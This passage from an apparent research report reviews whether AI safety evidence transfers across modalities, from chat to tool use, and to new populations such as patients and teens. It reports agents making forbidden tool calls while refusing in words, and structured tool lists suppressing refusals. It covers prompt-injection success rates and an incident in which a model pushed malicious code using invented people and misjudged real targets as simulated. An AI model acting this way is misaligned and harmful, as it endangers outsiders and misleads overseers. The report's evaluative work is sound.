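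The image version of a text test may not match the original, though. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) converted text tests for use with images and had people check 80 of the conversions. A quarter of those had missed at least one harmful concept. The older open models they tested also misread many of the converted requests. Refusals fell even among the requests the models understood, but anyone who ignored the misreadings could have mistaken a failure to understand a request for safe behaviour.

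Converted speech can also be unrealistically clear. Wang and colleagues discarded every recording in which a speech recogniser got more than 5 percent of the words wrong. This removed 9.2 percent of their clips in African-accented English and 6.8 percent in Indian-accented English, compared with 1.4 to 5.3 percent for the varieties of Chinese. The filter makes the comparison with text fairer, but it removes the recordings that a real product is most likely to misrecognise.

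The largest gap concerns everything in a recording apart from the words. Wang and colleagues wrote requests that would be harmless from an adult in a quiet room, then changed who was speaking, how they sounded or what was audible behind them, for example by having a child ask how to use a power drill. They gave the model credit only if it mentioned the relevant cue and then warned the user or declined. The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Pro.

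| Cue | Recognised it when asked directly | Responded safely to the audio | Responded safely when told in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

The models could usually recognise a child's voice and identify the right response, but they often answered as if an adult had asked, and GPT-4o-Audio did so every time. Anger was harder for them to detect. Telling them about it in writing helped only a little, so they also had trouble choosing how to respond. All the models had been reminded that the sound might matter, a reminder ordinary users wouldn't give.

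Software generated most of the voices. When three adults recorded some of the same material, including the angry requests, the average results changed by at most about three percentage points. The researchers didn't repeat the tests of children's voices or slurred speech with human recordings, so those results are less certain.

OpenAI has more recently gone beyond converted tests. The system card for *GPT-Live*, a set of voice models from 2026, describes new evaluations of the distinctive ways people use voice, which draw on observations from OpenAI's earlier Advanced Voice Mode. These observations are bridging evidence in the proper sense because they come from people talking to the product, and OpenAI could gather them only because it already had a voice product. The GPT-Live system also checks replies during the conversation. It can interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message, show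 sources of support as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

The developer of the assistant in the running example could reasonably use a converted test to check refusals of spoken requests, provided it added real accents and noisy rooms. The test would be a poor check of the crisis claim, because a typed message about suicide, read aloud in a calm computer voice, has none of the distress from which a listener might judge how urgent the situation is. Wang and colleagues tested anger but not despair, so the developer would need its own recordings, perhaps made by actors, and clinicians to judge whether the replies were safe.

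## Does safe behaviour in conversation carry over to taking actions?

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat will often carry it out once it has tools. Three studies from 2026 measured this gap, and their main results range from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Evidence from simulated websites, and from a British government test that went wrong in July 2026, suggests that a model can also take an action that it identifies as harmful when asked.

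### The same request with tools added

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each written in three versions. The first was plain chat, the second gave the model tools, such as one that changes a student's grade, and the third kept the tools and added the pressure or trickery of a jailbreak. A matching set of harmless requests brought the total to 2,304 prompts.

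Gupta and colleagues used twenty fixed rules to check the tool calls for problems such as a request for protected health data or a missing approval. They then took the requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call when the same model had tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, among refused requests | Unsafe call with tools and pressure, among refused requests |
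|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Refusals in chat were a poor guide to behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed more than twice as often once it had tools. Jailbreak-style pressure added fairly little, so most of the gap existed in ordinary tool use.

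The text assistant in the running example refuses 9,900 of the 10,000 harmful requests it receives each month. If giving it a browser turned 10 percent of those refusals into harmful actions, the lowest rate in the table, it would take 990 harmful actions a month, compared with the 100 harmful answers it gives now. The real number would be lower, because a browser is no use for many harmful requests, but the 99 percent refusal rate can't support a claim that the assistant is safe when browsing.

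In this study, the versions with tools also mention the tools by name, so the wording changes along with the setting. This weakens the comparison, because innocent wording can affect whether a model refuses. Adding safety reminders to the developer's standing instructions cut Gemma's rate of failed refusals from 25 to 3 percent, but Qwen's only from 63 to 39 percent.

### Refusals that come after the action

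In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models said with what they did in the same run. They gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools and asked for things like patients' records, usually with a jailbreak. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, in 219 of about 4,500 runs (5 percent) the model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message.

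The problem looks much larger when measured as a share of refusals. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79 percent) it had also made a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7 percent. In some runs, GPT-5.2 blanked out personal details in its reply while sending them in full through a tool.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. A model might open a file, see what is in it, and then decline to pass it on, but the test counts opening the file as a forbidden action. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, so some of the refusals may only have reported the block. Still, a filter that checks only the final reply would have marked all of these cases as safe.

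The blocking software did not detectably reduce the number of forbidden calls the models tried to make. Under neutral instructions, it did reduce how often personal data appeared in their replies, by 6 to 31 percentage points. A developer could therefore reasonably rely on such a safeguard in a safety case, but would have to present this as evidence about the safeguard, not the model.

### How a list of tools weakens refusal

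In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the setting. They kept each user's request word for word and added the text developers normally give an agent, describing its role, how to use tools, and what each tool does. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3 percent as an agent.

| Study | What changed | What counted as a failure | Result |
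|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Tools, plus wording that names them | An unsafe call after a refusal in chat | 10–52% of refused requests |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Nothing, since they compared words and actions in one run | A final refusal after a forbidden call | 5% of runs with safety reminders |
| Pan, Yang and colleagues | The agent's role, instructions and list of tools | A missing refusal | Refusals fell from 58% to 3% |

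About 95 percent of Llama's refusals disappeared, but a model that doesn't refuse may just give a vague answer or make a harmless call. Gupta and colleagues counted only unsafe calls, which probably explains part of the difference. Llama 3.1-8B is also an old and weak model. On another set of harmful agent tasks, it refused 5 percent, while GPT-5.4-mini refused 39 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash refused 40 percent. Nobody gave those two models the same tasks in chat, so we can't tell how many refusals either of them lost.

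To find the cause, Pan, Yang and colleagues used the refusal direction, the internal signal that also governs refusals of images and speech. They scored how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In Llama, the signal scored 0.93 in chat. Describing the agent's role made no real difference. The instructions lowered the score to 0.89, and the list of tools lowered it to 0.74. A chat prompt of about the same length scored 0.92, so length wasn't the reason.

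Developers usually describe tools in a structured format meant for software, with brackets, labels and data types. The score rose to 0.89 when the researchers rewrote the same descriptions as plain text, but reached only 0.78 when they kept the format and replaced the words with nonsense. The format therefore lowered the score more than the content did, and two other models showed the same pattern. Training may have taught models to treat this format as a cue to act.

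The researchers also pushed Llama's internal activity in the opposite direction to the change the format caused. Its refusal rate on harmful agent requests rose from 5 to 47.5 percent. A push twice as strong produced mostly garbled output, so the method is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a fix.

Gupta and colleagues found similar but less consistent results. The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of their five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. But restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated only 13 to 34 percent of unsafe calls in four of the models. It eliminated 90 percent in Gemma, almost always because the model stopped using tools. Removing the signal also made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often, when it should have made them refuse less, so the researchers may not have isolated refusal properly in those two models.

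Refusal therefore works in partly the same way in chat and in action. The signal that a model learned in chat still affects what it does when it acts, but the signal is often weaker and doesn't fully control the model's behaviour. The results also mean that the safety case should cover the format of the tool descriptions, because an engineer could easily change it without realising that this might affect refusals.

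Pan, Yang and colleagues built a safeguard based on their finding. Before the agent can use its tools, the same model checks whether the request is safe, using plain-text descriptions of the tools. Across four models, this check raised the average refusal rate for harmful tasks from 24 to 71 percent. The rate was 45 percent when the check used the structured format. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, refusing 66 percent of harmful tasks with the structured check and 57 percent with the plain-text one.

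### Harm that no single page reveals

Chat tests nearly always put the harm in the request. An agent that uses a browser can also cause harm by failing to connect facts from different pages. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 tasks of this kind. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client, Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. Another notes that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page warns against the booking, and nobody is trying to deceive the agent.

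A paired version of each task kept the same pages but stated the danger in one sentence of the user's instruction. General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Qwen and other developers took the harmful action in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs when they had to work out the danger themselves, but in 1.1 to 22 percent when the user stated it. They completed at least 91.8 percent of matching harmless tasks, so they were able to carry out this kind of task.

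The agents had almost always opened the page that contained the crucial fact. Zhou and colleagues also showed some of the models the same pages separately and asked whether to go ahead. With reasoning switched on, the models said to stop in 90 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks. As agents, they carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harms, and in more than four-fifths of those cases they said to stop when asked separately.

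The warning's location also mattered. One DeepSeek model, without reasoning, took the harmful action in 8 percent of runs when the warning was in the user's instruction and in 58 percent when the same sentence was in an email on the screen. Refusal tests in chat put the sign of danger in the user's message, where models are most likely to heed it. When the researchers replaced safety limits with spending limits, the agents ignored those on screen even more often, so the models seem to have general trouble acting on what they read during a task.

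### Safe agents and idle agents

The models from Anthropic and OpenAI did far better on SEAM's harmful tasks, but some also left much of the harmless work undone.

| Model and setting | Took the harmful action | Completed the harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | 0.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 83.6% |
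| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 24.2% |

GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort ran out of steps in 93 percent of the harmful tasks, so its 0.2 percent result is hardly evidence that it was cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort are more impressive because they avoided nearly all the harm while finishing most of the work.

Models also look safer in the other tests when they rarely use tools. Command R had the lowest rate in Gupta's study, but it used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests with neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other five models, but it used no tools at all in 74 percent of runs. Each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent of the runs where it used a tool.

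A safety case is particularly hard to extend when an agent causes little harm because it rarely finishes tasks. Developers are trying hard to make agents finish more tasks, so the evidence will probably no longer apply after the next upgrade. Testing the agent on harmless versions of the same tasks, like those in SEAM, is a simple way to find out whether it can finish them.

### The first task in a session

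Agents can also become safer as they work. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1-8B behaved safely 6 percent of the time when the harmful request came first, 39 percent after one ordinary task and 58 percent after 20. All seven models improved, by 9 to 52 percentage points.

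The ordinary tasks, such as checking a bank balance, had nothing to do with safety. Most of the gain remained when the researchers replaced the agent's replies with stock phrases, so the effect seems to come mainly from seeing the earlier requests. They suggest that these requests gradually activate a more careful "agent persona", but this is a guess.

Most agent tests present the harmful request first, so they may make an agent look more dangerous than it would be after several ordinary tasks. But a malicious user can always open a new session, so the assistant's developer would need to test harmful requests both at the start of a session and after ordinary work. The developer could also start each session with a few ordinary tasks, as Sun and colleagues recommend. This raised safety on an existing set of harmful tasks by 23 points on average, but they haven't shown that it works for the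 leading commercial models.

### What happened in July 2026

Simulated tests can differ from real use in ways that nobody notices. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated none of the studies highly on whether its findings would apply outside the experiment. Real incidents are therefore valuable evidence, even though they are few and messy.

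The most serious incident, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, happened during a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The models had to find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

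Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the Mythos 5 actions in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. The result therefore shouldn't be read as a product's failure rate. But in some runs an agent took these actions even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

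AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on grounds that didn't hold up, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

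Zhou and colleagues found the same gap with hot tubs and bookings, but the stakes here are much higher. Asking a model which actions are acceptable gives a developer evidence about the model's judgement in conversation, which would be a poor basis for a claim about what the model does during a long task.

Newer models behaved better in AISI's simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were better trained or because they were more aware of being tested. If greater awareness explains the improvement, it might not carry over to real use.

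AISI also made an extrapolation error. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The test environment was the same, but the evidence that it was safe came from weaker models.

A false assumption about the setting caused other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are uncommon, but it doesn't provide a failure rate, because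 most of those records showed no sign of internet access.

### What developers measured before launch

Developers test agents before releasing them. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's Operator, which used a browser on the user's behalf, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Most published figures concern prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email contains instructions to the agent that its user never intended.

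| Product | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 prompt-injection scenarios | 23% succeeded, compared with 62% without safeguards |
| Operator, January 2025 | 607 tasks with risky actions | It asked the user to confirm in 92% |
| Early Operator without safeguards | 100 typical tasks | 13 mistakes, five of them hard to undo or potentially serious |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 prompt-injection tests | 11.2% succeeded, compared with 23.6% without safeguards |

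These figures are old, and the products have improved. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded about 1 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in the company's browser extension. Anthropic said that even this rate was a meaningful risk.

The tests were run in the target setting and cover hazards that chat never had, which is what supporters of the strict view ask for. They are weaker as bridging evidence because each compares an agent with safeguards to one without. None gives a model the same harmful request with and without a browser, so we can learn little from them about how far the older evidence from chat still applies. A reviewer would also want to know what result would have stopped the launch, since 23 percent is a high failure rate for a product that can send emails.

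Anthropic's release plan was closer to a bridging study. The company began with 1,000 paying subscribers to learn from real browsing before expanding access, which resembles the gradual approach in E11A.

Outside researchers have compared a model's behaviour in chat with its behaviour as an agent. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study by Kumar and colleagues of a browser agent built on GPT-4o. The agent attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests to get past its refusals, although the model refused the same requests in chat. Because of the rewording, the study tested attacks as well as browsing, but a developer relying on GPT-4o's chat results would still have needed to know about it.

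Cost is not a good reason to leave out such a test. Cartagena and Teixeira did roughly 17,500 runs in two days for about $120. Zhou and colleagues spent about $20,000 on SEAM, which uses simulated websites and tasks of ten or more steps.

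## Does the evidence carry over to new users and settings?

Sometimes the model stays the same and only the users or the workplace change, as when doctors give children a drug tested on adults. The best measurements come from medicine, where language models that did very well on written cases helped members of the public no more than their usual sources did. Hospital prediction tools have often done worse at new sites, and chatbots that seemed safe enough for adults have failed some teenagers badly.

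### Members of the public with a medical problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each person read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, then listed possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

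When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Without a control group, a developer could have presented the 44 percent figure as a benefit of using the models.

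*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used Bean's data to work out where the loss arose.

| Who describes the problem, and who answers | Relevant condition named | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes a full description and the model answers | 95% | |
| A member of the public writes one message and the model answers | 83% | 12 |
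| A member of the public has a conversation and the model answers | 64% | 19 |
| A member of the public has a conversation and then decides | 34% | 30 |

These are rough estimates, because the size of each loss depends on the order in which the researchers make the changes. A developer could have found the first two losses by reading conversations, but finding the last one, which is about half of the total, requires checking what real people decide.

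Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Users' final lists were slightly better, at 39 percent. Two users described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

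Doctors learn to ask for missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 after reading the referral letter and taking a history. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models have enough knowledge to ask these questions, but that training rewards them for continuing the text they have rather than identifying what is missing from it.

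The usual tests without human participants would not have revealed how often users failed. In several cases, models scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of their users succeeded. A language model playing the patient in place of the participants named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and its results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

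The fall from 95 to 34 percent was so large that a trial with only 50 real people would probably have exposed it. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they weren't in pain or frightened. Still, a higher exam score wouldn't show that the problem is solved, since these models already did well on exams.

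OpenAI launched a health product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the product recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, its advice in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the format of such tests affects the failure rate they measure. The test used written cases, so it can't show how often real users would come to harm. But adding a dismissive relative to a written case takes almost no effort, and any developer could do it before launch.

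### Trained users and real patients

A language model can help trained users much more than it helps the public. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. The students could probably describe a case in medical terms and recognise a poor suggestion. A developer who tested the model only with such students would badly overestimate how much it helps the public.

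Tests on real patient records also reveal mistakes that exam questions miss. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b check the records of 277 patients in north-west England for unsafe prescriptions. It flagged every patient who had a problem, but got all the problems and the remedy right for only 46.9 percent of patients. Mistakes about context, such as applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient or misunderstanding how the health service works, outnumbered factual errors by six to one.

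One clinician graded the results, and nobody acted on the model's advice, so the study doesn't show how many patients the advice would have harmed. But it shows that a single clinician can do such a check within two months, in this case October and November 2025, without putting any patient at risk.

Bengio and colleagues cite a much larger study as evidence that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe responses across a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. That study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, is a developer's own safety check of an AI agent for patient education and follow-up calls. More than 6,000 clinicians took part, and the share of correct advice rose from about 80 percent in the first version to 99.4 percent in the fourth. The study is good evidence that clinicians can find and help fix errors, but weaker evidence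 about harm in ordinary care.

An AI assistant may improve the decisions clinicians record without making patients healthier. Normand and colleagues describe a study of 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, in which clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial of such an assistant with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians who had the assistant wrote better notes and treatment plans. But treatment failed for 2.2 percent of their patients and 2.0 percent of the other patients, which was not a significant difference after adjusting for variation between clinicians and clinics.

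The trial found no sign that the assistant harmed patients, and it can't rule out a modest benefit. Expert reviewers rated about 4 percent of the assistant's most serious warnings as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Because clinicians could overrule such advice, the safety result applies to the assistant and clinician together. A member of the public might not know to overrule it.

The reference material that a hospital connects to a model can matter more than the choice of model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on radiology questions in six set-ups, which differed in what reference material the models received and how they received it. The set-up explained more of the variation in results than the model family did on every safety measure. A hospital that replaces the developer's reference material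 with its own should therefore repeat at least some of the tests.

### Hospital prediction tools at new sites

Good test results at one hospital may not carry over to another. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) tested a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its score for ranking patients with pneumonia above those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.82 at a third. The network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one of the two. It could therefore improve its score by recognising the hospital, which didn't help elsewhere.

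A well-known failure involves a tool from Epic, a company whose software stores patient records at many US hospitals. The tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the same kind of scale. At the alert level the study used, the tool missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays.

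Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the tool before using it. Tuning the alert level can trade missed cases against false alarms, but it can't improve how well the tool ranks patients.

Later studies supported the Michigan result. Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 that the tool's scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, and the score fell to 0.53. The tool seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection. Doctors' habits differ between hospitals, so this could also explain some of the variation in scores. In 2022 Epic overhauled the tool and began recommending that it be trained on each hospital's own data before use.

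Moving a tool to a new site can cause trouble even if it recognises sick patients equally well everywhere. Suppose it catches 80 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of other patients. At a site where 10 percent of patients have sepsis, 47 percent of its alerts are correct. At a site where only 2 percent have it, 14 percent are correct, and staff may start to ignore the alerts.

Wong and colleagues used existing records, so any hospital with good records could have done the same before switching on the alerts. A hospital can also run a tool for a few weeks and record its predictions without showing them to anyone. For a chatbot, Williams and colleagues' method of replaying old conversations is similar, but it can represent a new group of users only if the records already include some of them.

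### Teenagers

Most early safety tests of chatbots didn't treat teenagers as a separate population. Bengio and colleagues describe a test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions related to suicide. All three reliably refused dangerous requests for instructions and answered very low-risk factual questions, but they differed on questions of intermediate risk. Bengio and colleagues also note that specialist chatbots can produce small to moderate improvements in depression. These results provide little evidence about a 14-year-old who talks to the same companion chatbot every night.

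In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. But in August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

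Neither death proves that a user's age changes how a model behaves, and long conversations may weaken safeguards for adults too. But teenagers may be more easily influenced, and 72 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion, according to a 2025 survey by the US non-profit Common Sense Media.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford lab reported tests in which adults posed as teenagers. The leading chatbots often responded well to a single explicit message about self-harm but missed warning signs spread over a longer conversation. Developers could have run this test before launch without involving a child. They should also repeat each conversation with an adult persona to show whether the user's age or the length of the conversation caused the failure.

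Developers and regulators have since introduced several requirements.

| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | US Federal Trade Commission | It ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parents can set limits on a teenager's account and may get an alert about acute distress |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | It ended open-ended chat for users under 18 |
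| January 2026 | California | Companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal users, and must remind known minors to take a break every three hours |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT began to estimate users' ages and apply stricter settings to likely minors |
| March 2026 | Australia | Industry codes began to require age checks for chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm content |

Character.AI responded by restricting who it serves, while OpenAI gave teenagers a different version of its product. Both approaches depend on identifying teenagers correctly, and age checks will always miss some. A safety case that assumes adult users should therefore include how often the age check fails and what happens to the teenagers it misses. California's law is useful, but it doesn't require evidence from tests with teenage users before launch.

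### Speakers of other languages

Refusals learned in English can fail in languages that are rare in the training data. Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), translated harmful requests into several such languages. An attacker who could try each request in all of these languages succeeded with 79 percent of the requests, versus under 1 percent in English. In 2025, however, a group of government AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages and found smaller differences, which varied by language and type of harm.

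The newest evidence suggests that the gap now depends heavily on which model people can afford. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared medical answers in English and Hausa, a major West African language. A top model followed clinical guidelines in Hausa for every form of question, including emergencies and leading questions, but the smaller models that a poorly funded clinic could run did not. If a developer tested such a model only in English, the resulting safety claim may hold for English but doesn't apply to Hausa.

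The study was small, with 128 responses about three conditions, and service errors left gaps in the leading model's results. But it compared the two languages directly. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* found that a model kept underestimating urgent symptoms in Japanese, even with settings that made its answers more consistent. The test had no English version, so the result doesn't show whether the language was the cause.

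The cheapest useful check is a paired test in which native speakers translate a few hundred requests and judge the replies. It should use the version of the model that users will get, since smaller or compressed versions may behave differently. Automatic translation and grading would save money, but garbled requests could distort the results, as in the converted image tests.

The crisis claim in the running example needs another check, because the right helpline depends on the user's country. In Bean's study, one model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and recommended Australia's emergency number.

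### Stating what a finding covers

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to state which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems their findings apply to, and what further evidence would extend those findings. A trial tests one combination of these, but readers tend to treat the result as a fact about AI in general.

The studies above are easy to misuse in this way.

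| Study | People | Task and system | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | English-speaking adults in the UK | Ten invented scenarios, with three models from 2024 | Real patients, teenagers and newer models |
| The trial with medical students | 68 students | Rheumatology cases, with a language model | Members of the public |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians and patients at 16 Kenyan clinics | Ordinary visits, with an assistant built into the records | Patients who use a chatbot alone |
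| Normand and colleagues | 277 adult patients in England | Past prescriptions, with gpt-oss-120b | Live use, where a clinician can question the advice |

Titles can mislead as well. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review published in October 2026, found only four studies, all from rich countries. All the tools studied followed fixed rules, so the review's findings don't apply to language models.

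Raman and colleagues want the designers of a test to fill in a short card. It records who wrote the questions, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether there is a conversation, and who makes the final decision. Anyone planning to use the model then marks which of these conditions hold in their own setting. Almost none of the conditions in Bean's original test of the models alone would hold for a patient at home.

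This kind of card would help the university that wants the text assistant for student counselling. The developer might state on it that clinicians rated the assistant's replies to adults who typed short messages in English. The university could see that 17-year-olds, foreign students and conversations lasting weeks all fall outside the evidence. Clinicians also rated only the replies, so nobody knows whether students act on them. The pilot that supporters of bridging studies recommend could test this.

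Developers could use scope statements as disclaimers, listing narrow limits and then selling the product to everyone. This is a real risk because using a chatbot outside its stated limits, unlike using a drug off-label, doesn't require a doctor's approval. A scope statement is therefore useful only if someone compares it with the people who actually use the product and acts when they don't match.

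## How much testing a bridging study needs

A developer can use a bridging study to show either that failures in the new setting are rarer than some limit, or that the system isn't much worse in the new setting than in the old one. Either way, the number of tests needed grows quickly as failures get rarer.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the assistant in the running example hears 299 harmful spoken requests and refuses all of them. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of 299 refusals in a row would be 0.99^299, or about 5 percent, and a higher rate would make a clean run even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* independent tests without a failure:

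upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Harmful answers a month at that rate, from 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

A single failure makes the requirement considerably higher. For a 1 percent bound, the developer would then need 473 tests instead of 299.

Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. EMA's *Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. The agency accepts 100 patients treated for a year, because if none of them has a serious side effect, the true yearly rate is probably no more than 3 percent. It expects about 1,500 patients in total and doesn't expect trials to characterise side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people.

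AI developers can afford to do better when they test refusals. At the price Cartagena and Teixeira paid for their agent tests, 2,995 runs would cost about $20.

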